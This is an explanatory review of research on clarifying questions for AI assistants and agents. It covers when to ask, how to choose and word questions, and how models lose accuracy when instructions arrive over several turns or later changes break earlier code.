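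In SAGE-Agent, a language model proposes possible tool calls and marks the fields it can't fill. The system treats the remaining options for an unfilled field as equally likely, so if there are two, each gets a probability of one half. It multiplies the fields' probabilities to get the probability of a complete call. A question's value is the expected increase in the probability of the best call, minus a penalty if the system has already asked about the same field. SAGE-Agent stops asking when the best remaining question would add too little.

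The sales summary could cover either of two periods and take either of two forms, so each of the four possible calls starts with a 25% chance of being right. Asking about the period raises the best call to 50%, and then asking about the form raises it to 100%. SAGE-Agent would ask both questions unless its threshold for acting were 50% or lower. Its formula doesn't account for the fact that quarterly figures usually go on one page, and it treats a wrong format and a wrong payment as equally bad. It also counts any filled field as certain, so SAGE-Agent wouldn't question a "full year" that the model had made up.

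Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with a simulated user on tasks such as editing documents, trading stocks and booking travel. When requests were ambiguous, SAGE-Agent running on GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls completely right, against 55.7% for the strongest alternative method, and asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56. Much of this reduction seems to come from avoiding repeated questions. In a smaller test, penalizing repeated questions cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%.

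Even when the request already contained all the information needed, SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions per task, compared with at least 2.10 for the other methods.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent on a long task may not find a gap in its instructions until halfway through, when some of its work already depends on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

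One study measured how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses its value during a task. It used 84 task variants with some information removed and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally took. The information came in a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of the information separately from the agents' ability to notice that it was missing. For comparison, some agents had the full request from the start and others never received the missing part. The study covered more than 6,000 runs across four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

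The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal is missing, the agent isn't told what to produce. When an input is missing, it isn't told where the data is, and when a constraint is missing, it isn't told a rule the result must follow. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real code.

| Test and missing detail | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
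|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues explain this by how much of the finished work depends on the missing detail, since the goal affects nearly everything that follows. In one task, agents that didn't know the user wanted a CSV file chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had already built their work around JSON and had to throw away three to five steps. Agents that lack an input can sometimes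 find it by exploring, so an early answer helps them less.

The study's abstract makes a stronger claim, that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The results don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents told the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents never told. The clearest case of harm from a late answer is the input row for MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% with a late answer and 33% with none. But each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of that size could be chance. A third set of tasks, which simulated office work, provides little evidence about timing because agents rarely succeeded even with the full request.

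Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which agents could choose whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and to ask for it, so these rates don't show how often the models would ask without that instruction. They call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems unfair because every task had something missing and it asked in only about half of its sessions.

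The results suggest that an assistant should ask any questions about what to produce within the first few steps. It can take a quick look at the calendar or the files first, but it shouldn't wait until it has written half the report.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers also give their models general guidance on when to ask. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also tells them to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This is close to the value-of-information rule without the numbers, since a question is more useful when the assumption changes what the model does and when a mistake would be serious.

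OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what the user wants. The model can therefore check more sources before it asks. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user always presents to the board with slides doesn't need to ask which format to use.

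The change is probably modest in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in hard cases. The phrase "as appropriate" is also little help there, because it leaves the model to judge how likely its guess is to be right and how much a question would bother the user.

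### The case for asking first

A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it, which is an argument for asking more questions. In the sales example, the user lost only 4 minutes to a wrong version because they saw the line at the top of the page. Suppose the user sometimes misses that line and then loses 60 minutes because the wrong summary reaches the board. If they miss it more than one time in sixteen, asking one question is better than asking none. If they miss it more than about one time in five, the assistant should ask about both the period and the form.

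An overconfident assistant will also skip questions when it has misread the request. Asking somewhat more often than the formula implies is a reasonable protection against this, especially before a long task. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded about twice as often as agents that never learned it. Stating an assumption also doesn't help if the mistake can't be corrected, as when an assistant has already emailed the wrong summary to the directors.

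### The case for acting on a stated assumption

The argument for going ahead is that users can't always answer. The formula treats the user's reply as reliable, but the user in the sales example had a draft to react to, and might well have said "one page" if asked before seeing it. In that case, the question would have taken 3 minutes and the assistant would still have produced the wrong document.

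A draft lets the user check all the assistant's assumptions at once, including ones the assistant didn't know it was making. If the assistant has used forecasts where the user wanted actual sales, asking which period to cover won't reveal the mistake, but the draft might. A wrong guess is also easy to fix when the assistant can redo a short summary in seconds.

Questions can also hold up the work. A user who sends a request and goes into an hour-long meeting would probably prefer to come back to a summary with its assumptions at the top than to a question about which period it should cover. If the guess is wrong, the user loses a few minutes of reading, and the assistant has already collected some of the figures it needs. Late corrections can still work well. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the expected steps recovered about two thirds of the success they would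 otherwise have lost.

For a short document that the user will read before anyone else does, this seems to me the stronger case.

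## Choosing and wording the question

An assistant that has decided to ask a question usually has several to choose from. For the sales summary, it could ask about the period, the form, the currency or the font. To choose well, it has to consider what it would learn from each answer and what it would then do differently.

### Measuring information in bits

Information gain is the expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Intent-Sim calculates entropy over simulated replies, and the same formula works for the versions of the summary the user might want.

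In the sales example, the invented probabilities were 0.4 for one page on last quarter, 0.4 for full-year slides, and 0.1 for each of the other two versions. The entropy is

−(2 × 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.72 bits

If the assistant asks about the period, the user is equally likely to say "last quarter" or "full year". Either answer leaves two versions, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The question therefore has an information gain of 1 bit and raises the assistant's chance of guessing the right version from 0.4 to 0.8.

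Asking about the form gives the same numbers, because the probabilities are symmetrical. Asking about the period is still better, because the user already knows the period but hasn't yet thought about the form.

### A question that changes nothing

Suppose the assistant has eight fonts to choose from and thinks the user is equally likely to name any of them. Asking which one to use would remove log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, three times as much as the question about the period. An assistant that chose questions by information gain alone would therefore ask about the font first, even if the user doesn't really mind which font the board sees and the answer is worth nothing.

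One fix is to count only uncertainty about things the user cares about. That rules out the font, but bits still don't measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the user wants the figures rounded to thousands, and a wrong guess wastes one minute. There is also a 10% chance that the figures should include a company the firm has just bought, and a wrong guess wastes an hour. On average, asking about rounding removes 1 bit and saves half a minute, while asking about the new company removes only 0.47 bits but saves 6 minutes.

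*From Questions to Decisions* has a similar example, in which an agent has to find the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. With the correct prices, the best blend earns $2,800. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, the agent would expect $3,250, and with an outdated price for maltose, it would expect $5,110. Correcting either price lowers the expected profit, but only correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, so an agent that never asks about glucose syrup will overestimate its profit but still choose the right blend.

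### Ranking questions by expected value

Researchers were using expected value to choose clarifying questions before language models could write good ones. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, worked with posts from online help forums. In their example, someone wants help with configuring environment variables on a computer that runs Ubuntu, and a helper could ask one of three questions:

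- **Which version of Ubuntu do you have?** The poster can probably answer this, and the answer is likely to help.
- **What is the make of your wifi card?** The answer is unlikely to help.
- **Are you running this exact version, with this exact kernel, on this type of processor?** This is too specific, since a "no" tells the helper very little.

Their method ranks questions in four steps:

1. It finds ten similar posts and collects the question someone asked about each, along with the information the poster then added. The original post is one of the ten, so its own question is among the candidates.
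2. For each question, a neural network estimates how likely each of the collected answers is.
3. A second network estimates how useful each answer would be as an addition to the post.
4. The method multiplies probability by usefulness, adds up the results for each question, and puts the highest total first.

Rao and Daumé trained the networks on about 77,000 posts, each with a question and an answer. They asked pairs of experts to choose the best question for each of 500 posts. The method's first choice matched at least one expert's choice 27.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the neural methods no longer differed significantly. In the training data, a useful answer was one that a poster had given to that question, whether or not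 it led to a solution.

The experts rarely agreed on the best question, but they usually accepted each other's choice as reasonable. For about 85% of the posts, both experts approved more than two of the same questions. An assistant may therefore not need to find the best question, as long as it avoids useless ones.

### Rewarding a model for information gain

A language model can write its own questions, but something still has to score them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles retail and airline requests. Training works as follows:

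1. The agent makes a tool call, such as looking up an order, and gets a result.
2. The clarifier reads the conversation and the result, and writes several candidate questions. It can also choose not to ask.
3. A simulated user answers each question, but gives details only if the question is specific and relevant.
4. The system calculates how probable the clarifier finds the user's true goal before and after each exchange. The reward is the increase in log-probability, averaged over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the goal.
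5. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely.

The clarifier receives a reward of 0 for not asking and can receive less than 0 for a question that adds only distracting material, so it learns when to ask as well as what to ask.

The simulated user has to be strict, because if it revealed the goal after any question, the clarifier could earn high rewards for vague questions. In the sessions where Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask, the simulated user supplied the missing details whatever the agent asked, so the sessions show when and how often agents asked but not whether their questions were good.

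This reward would be low for a question about fonts unless the user's goal specified a font. But it weights every token in the goal equally, so it doesn't reflect that booking the wrong flight is worse than ordering the wrong colour.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. With an untrained clarifier more than four times the size, the success rate was 23.0%, with 2.6 questions per task. The trained clarifier raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.4 on retail tasks. On 50 airline tasks, 5.4 points is fewer than three more successes per agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

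They also tried rewarding the clarifier for questions that another language model judged to be good. With one of the agents, this version did as well as the original on retail tasks, but it succeeded on only 8.0% of airline tasks, which was worse than both the information-gain version (17.3%) and no clarifier (14.3%).

The same agent succeeded on 18% of tasks when it had the user's full goal from the start, and on 17.8% when it used the trained clarifier. The questions therefore made up for nearly all of the missing information, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

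### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions*, tests this on 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries and scheduling nurses. An operator, played by a person or a simulated user, knows the facts missing from the agent's records.

In one task, the agent must plan rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change it. Vehicle 2's deadline is one of the benchmark's controls, called "twins" because they sound as important as the relevant facts. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about relevant facts more often than about twins.

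To value a fact, a solver looks for the plan that does least badly whether the fact is true or false. The value is 0 if one plan is best in both cases, and 1 if no plan works in both. It depends on what other facts the agent has. The deadline for vehicle 1 is worth 0.353 when the agent has only the records, but 0.007 when it has all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth 0 by itself, but 0.141 when the agent has the rest.

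The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent can't ask "Any other constraints?" The agent submits a first plan and can revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it. The table shows results for four models with a simulated operator. A plan is unworkable if it breaks at least one of the task's true constraints.

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
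|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. On a set of 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those tasks and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

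Revised plans are a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions, because the agent also learns from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58% after revisions.

The ban on broad questions makes Ask2Decide harder than many real conversations. If an assistant asked a dispatcher "Is anything different today?", the dispatcher would probably mention that a driver has to be back by 10:00. The results are good evidence that models struggle to work out which specific facts matter, but they don't show how well a model would do with a colleague who answers broad questions.

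The study also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They could see the missing facts and whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. Both had instructions to answer only specific questions, so people might be more forthcoming in real work, but the difference between them is large. The researchers therefore adjusted the simulated operator to reply more like the participants before testing the four models.

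An assistant that gets the reply "That won't work" may therefore need to ask which part is wrong.

### Yes/no questions, options and open questions

The format of a question limits how much the answer can reveal. A yes or no removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice of four options removes at most 2. In the sales example, asking "Do you want last quarter on one page?" would remove 0.97 bits on average, and a "no" would leave three possible versions. Having the user choose from all four versions would remove the full 1.72 bits, but the user would have more to read.

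*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared clarifying questions that people and language models wrote for web searches. Of the human questions, 81% were yes/no and 10% were multiple choice. In the study's most successful method, GPT-4 writes questions at several levels of randomness. A model then scores each question for relevance and for how much it would clarify the request, and the method keeps the ten best. Of these questions, 73% were multiple choice. Crowd workers ranked this set the most helpful of five and the human questions last.

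GPT-4's questions also led to better search results. With simulated answers, one search system scored 0.704 using GPT-4's questions and 0.622 using the human ones, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents come first. The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because the same system scored 0.693 with a simpler GPT prompt's questions, 70% of which were yes/no.

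GPT-4's questions were harder to read than the human questions, averaging 16 words and a ninth-grade reading level, compared with 10 words and a fifth-grade level.

Yes/no questions make sense when the answer depends on a single condition. Siro and colleagues also looked at questions about eligibility under official rules, which might depend on a person's age or employment status. For these, 99% of the human clarifying questions were yes/no.

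Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, compared response formats more directly by asking 50 people to act as clients of a design company and describe an imaginary project. Some chose from options and others wrote freely, with or without an AI assistant. Choosing from options produced clearer answers, but people rated the tool as less dependable, a rating that covers how predictable it felt and how much control they had. An assistant might combine these benefits by offering options and letting the user write something else.

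Options can also explain what each choice would mean. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, used a simple rule to write example questions for training a model:

- With two or three options, give a short answer or description for each.
- With about four to eight, list them without further explanation.
- With more, ask an open question.

For example, a user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken. The assistant replies that Welsh and Breton are, and that Cornish died out but has been revived, then asks which one the user means. That reply may already give the user the answer they need. Answering before asking is a sensible rule, but the researchers used it to build their dataset, so it isn't evidence of what users prefer.

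*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests a prompt that discourages models from listing every possible meaning before they ask. In its example, a user asks about the "City-County Building" and the assistant replies, "Which city or location do you mean?" Many cities could have such a building, so the rule from He and colleagues would also lead to an open question.

There is little direct evidence on whether explaining the trade-offs between options helps, but the sales example shows why it might. If the assistant had said "One page is quicker to read, but slides are easier to show on a screen," the user might have remembered that the finance director would be presenting the figures.

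An open question can bring up something the assistant hadn't considered. If the assistant asks "Last quarter or the full year?", a user who wants a sales summary for the year to date may pick the closest option, whereas "Which period should it cover?" would get the right answer. Asking what the summary is for might settle several details at once. Taylor's librarians similarly found it useful to ask why a reader wanted something. But open questions leave more of the thinking to the user, who may answer vaguely if the question is vague.

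### One question at a time or several together

The earlier calculation for the sales summary assumed that each question takes 3 minutes of the user's time. Suppose 2 of those minutes come from the interruption and 1 from reading and answering. Asking about the period and the form in one message would then take 4 minutes and leave nothing to guess. Asking only about the period would take an expected 5 minutes, including the risk of guessing the wrong form, so asking both together is now the better choice.

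In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from programming problems and measured how quickly coding agents recovered them. GPT5-Coder recovered details after an average of 1.49 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder after 2.40, not counting details they never recovered. The measure counts turns rather than questions, so an agent could score well by asking ten questions in its first message, even though Li and colleagues argue that ten vague questions are less useful than one precise question.

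Users may also answer only some of the questions. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) gives an example in which a coding assistant asks what data a function should return and what to do if the request for that data fails. The user answers only the first question, and the assistant decides for itself how to handle failures. Ten students rated this assistant's questions as more precise and focused than an untrained model's in 68% of cases. That comparison doesn't show whether the assistant should have asked its questions separately.

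Some tests require agents to ask one question at a time. The simulated user in *AskToAct* (2025) refuses to answer several at once, so success on that test doesn't show that real users prefer separate questions.

Without a direct comparison, it makes sense to look at how the questions depend on each other. An assistant can ask two short, independent questions in one message, as long as it doesn't put them in a long answer where the user may overlook them. If the answer to one question could make the other unnecessary, the assistant should ask that question first. For example, if the user says the summary will be shown on a screen, the assistant no longer needs to ask whether they want slides.

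## Carrying answers and corrections into the task

A good question is wasted if the assistant doesn't use the answer properly. After each reply, whether it answers a question, corrects a draft or adds a requirement, the assistant has to:

1. record the new detail;
2. drop the readings of the request that it rules out;
3. settle any conflict with what the user said earlier;
4. keep what the user has already settled;
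5. redo only the work that the change affects.

### A task record over three turns

A task record is a short list describing the assistant's current understanding of the task. The table shows how the record for the sales summary could change over three user messages. The user writes the third after seeing a one-page draft: "Make it slides, and show the same quarter last year next to it."

| | After the request | After "Last quarter" | After the correction |
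|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Open | Last quarter (user) | Last quarter (user) |
| Comparison | None | None | Same quarter last year (user) |
| Form | Open | One page (assumed) | Slides (user) |
| Figures | Actual sales (assumed) | Actual sales (assumed) | Actual sales (assumed) |
| Next step | Ask about the period | Write the page | Fetch last year's figures, reuse last quarter's, build slides |

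The second message rules out both full-year documents. The request for slides in the third message conflicts only with the assistant's own guess, so the assistant drops that guess. The record should therefore show where each detail came from.

The phrase "next to it" shows that the user still wants last quarter and is adding last year as a comparison. If the user had written only "What about last year?", the assistant couldn't have told whether to add last year or replace last quarter with it, and another question might have been worth asking.

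When two statements from the user conflict, the later one usually replaces the earlier one, but a narrower statement may only add an exception. For example, a user who wants figures in thousands may still want the exact total on the last slide.

"Actual sales" remains an assumption even after the user has read the draft, because they may not have noticed it. The assistant can reuse last quarter's totals, which the correction doesn't affect. Rebuilding everything might introduce mistakes into figures the user had already checked.

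### Withdrawn details that come back

Users also mention changes they don't want. If someone reviewing a summary writes "Should we add forecasts? No, leave them out," the assistant should leave the summary unchanged. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that merely mentioning a rejected change can derail a model's work. In its tests, which covered tool calls, code, databases and mathematics, requirements that the user had replaced caused similar trouble.

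*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, in which a requirement that still applies stops affecting a model's answers, from "revocation inertia", in which a requirement the user has withdrawn continues to affect them. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a test for a related problem, in which the model may already have adopted one reading of an unclear request when a later message rules it out. This is a particular concern in code because an early assumption can become part of a program's structure, and changing a few words won't remove it.

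An accurate task record doesn't solve this by itself. *StateWise* (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to track which constraints currently applied. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but didn't reliably follow their own records. Every version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on worked examples returned to withdrawn constraints about twice as often as the original model, and no such version of Qwen2.5-7B did so less often than its original.

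Most of these relapses involved rules such as avoiding commas or digits, which a model can easily keep following by habit. A further training stage removed most of the relapses but didn't make the records more accurate. An assistant should therefore keep the record up to date and check its finished draft against it.

### Asking well and answering badly

Models can also learn when to ask without getting much better at the task. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company finances in which some questions were ambiguous. Before training, both models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly. Afterward, Llama-3-8B asked for clarification on 68% of them and Qwen2.5-7B on 71%, while both still answered nearly all the clear questions without asking.

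The final answers improved much less. When the trained models asked about an ambiguous question, Llama then answered correctly 28% of the time and Qwen 18%. Including the ambiguous questions they failed to ask about, the figures were only 19% and 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that models' main difficulty is using the user's reply. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the figures also include cases where the model asked about the wrong thing. In those cases the simulated user replied only that the question was irrelevant, so the model never received the missing detail. To separate the two problems, a test could give every model the right question and its answer, and score only what the model does next.

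### Complete instructions given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a model receives the same information over several messages instead of all at once. They started with 600 complete instructions from existing tests, which covered code, database queries, tool calls, mathematics, table captions and long summaries. They split each one as follows:

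1. A language model divided the instruction into separate pieces of information.
2. It rewrote each piece as a chat message, with the overall goal first.
3. The researchers put the pieces back together in one message and dropped the instruction if models scored less than 80% as well as on the original.
4. They checked and edited the remaining pieces by hand.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. If the assistant answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be 3 hours instead of the correct 5.

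For most tasks, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, until the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. No one told the assistant that more information was coming. Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a list of all the pieces in one message, and one piece per turn.

Laban and colleagues describe the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%, but their detailed scores show a larger drop. On the four tasks they marked as either right or wrong, the average across the 15 models fell from 84% to 49%. Across all six tasks, the average relative loss was 39%.

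With the pieces listed in one message, the models scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem. But in translation, the same two models did about as well when each message added two more sentences as when they received the whole text at once, presumably because new sentences rarely change how the earlier ones should be translated.

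### Lower ability or lower reliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task or because it succeeds less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores over the ten attempts at each instruction:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th-percentile score, which represents a good attempt.
- **Unreliability** is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good attempt and a bad one.

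When the instructions came in pieces, the models' aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from one attempt to the next.

These measures exaggerate the contrast between aptitude and unreliability on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in five attempts out of ten gets the best possible score for aptitude and the worst possible score for unreliability, even if it used to succeed every time. A user who makes the request once still has an even chance of getting a wrong answer.

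Setting the randomness of the models' replies to its lowest level still left unreliability at around 30 points, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, based on patterns in the conversations:

- **Answering too early.** On the code and mathematics tasks, the average score was 31% when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth.
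- **Building on a wrong answer.** The models tended to patch their earlier attempts instead of dropping the assumptions behind them. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.
- **Neglecting the middle.** In the summary task, where each message added new documents, the models favoured the first and last messages over those in between.
- **Writing too much.** Long replies contain more assumptions, and the model may later confuse these with what the user asked for.

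These patterns don't prove what caused the failures. The models may have waited longer on problems they understood better, for example.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of earlier replies more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. In finished conversations, they replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Because successes outnumbered failures, the overall success rate rose by only about 6 percentage points.

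The effect also depended on the task. Across all five models in the study, removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tool calls but lowered them by 13 on code. One likely reason for the drop on code is that earlier replies in a coding conversation contain code worth keeping.

### What newer models do

The 2025 figures come from models that newer ones have since replaced. When Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the same six kinds of task, every model still did worse with instructions in pieces:

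| Model | Points lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o appears in both studies, and it lost about 28 points in the scores Laban and colleagues published. The setups therefore differ enough that losses are safe to compare only within each study. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V3.2, also newer, lost slightly more. Neither study covers the GPT-6 models.

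In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran a similar experiment on systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They took 750 questions that each require several facts and split them across messages. For example, "Who married a man who starred in Marcus Welby, M.D.?" became three messages, with the name of the programme in the last. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

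Across ten models and seven search methods, the average score fell by 5.1 points (11.7%) when each search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when each search used only the latest message. As in the earlier study, good attempts got only slightly worse, while unreliability rose by 47%.

Some of the loss came from the search. When Handa and Azad put all the pieces of a question in one message, a common keyword method found far fewer of the relevant passages than it did with the original question. The model also failed to combine the evidence properly. Even when the system had found every relevant passage in both versions, answers scored 11.6 points lower if the question had come in pieces.

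One model, Google's open Gemma-4-31B, lost an average of only 0.7 points from its single-turn performance when it could search, though its unreliability nearly doubled. It ranked fifth of the ten models on complete questions. Llama-3.3-70B started 5.1 points ahead of it and ended up level. Tests on complete questions therefore don't show which model will perform best in a long conversation.

The scoring favored long conversations because it counted the best answer the model gave at any point. A user who relied on the last answer might see a bigger loss, including with Gemma.

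Simulated users reveal information in neat pieces, so evidence from real conversations is useful too. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on patients' messages from 238 Reddit threads in which patients questioned physicians. GPT-4o then compared every answer, including its own, with the physician's. Wrong answers were roughly three times as common at the third question as at the first. After one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model.

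These figures alone don't show that one mistake causes the next, because some patients' questions are harder throughout. The patients were also replying to physicians, so their follow-ups may not have fitted the model's previous answer.

### Changes that break earlier work

So far, most of the later messages have completed a request. In programming, they often change something that already works. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, took 542 small Python tasks and put each through the same eight turns:

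1. Write the function.
2. Reject invalid inputs.
3. Accept numbers written as text.
4. Store results so that the program can reuse them.
5. Add a new feature.
6. Reorganise the code into a class, a different program structure.
7. Add logging and usage statistics.
8. Make it faster.

Each request also included an instruction to preserve what earlier turns had established. After every turn, Ma and colleagues reran the tests for the original function, adjusting them slightly once the code had become a class.

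Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks ended with fewer of these tests passing than at the beginning. GPT-4o's average fell from 90% to 72%, DeepSeek-V3's from 88% to 76%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76% to 32%. For five of the six models, the largest drop came at the second or third turn. These are older models, and the study includes none of the newer ones that Li and colleagues tested.

Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. Forgetting an earlier requirement accounted for 21% of them, while conflicts between new code and earlier requirements accounted for 56%. About half of the conflicts involved overly strict validation that rejected valid inputs. In most of the others, new logic contradicted the old. Another 11% of the failures came mainly from programs becoming too complex for the model to handle, and the rest were mistakes in the first version.

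The sales summary could fail in the same way. If the assistant adds last year's figures and changes the scale of a chart to fit them, a label that was correct may become wrong. Reminding the assistant of the user's requirements may not help, because it hasn't forgotten the label.

### Restating all the requirements

The simplest remedy is to repeat everything the user has asked for. Laban and colleagues tried this on two models, repeating the requests either once at the end of the conversation or in every message. The table shows accuracy on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

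| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Pieces, with earlier ones restated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, while restating it every turn recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Neither worked nearly as well as giving the model all the pieces in a single message, probably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation.

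In Handa and Azad's tests, restating everything at the end worked better with some search methods than with others. With the three that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the question, it recovered 92% to 123% of the loss, so some did better than with the original question. With the other four, which use the full wording directly, it recovered only 7% to 39%.

Ma and colleagues put a reminder of all earlier requirements before each new programming request. At the end of the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B passed 36% of the original tests with the reminder and 32% without it. DeepSeek-V3 passed 80% with the reminder and 76% without it, but by chance it had also started higher with the reminder, at 91% rather than 88%. Its score fell about 11 points with the reminder and 12 without it, so the reminder may have helped it very little.

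### Testing after each change

Ma and colleagues had more success with a method that checks the code after each turn. If the new version passes fewer of the original tests than the previous one, the system gives the model the last version that passed and lets it try the change once more. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 finished at 88% and Llama-3.1-8B at 47%. Adding the reminder made both results slightly worse.

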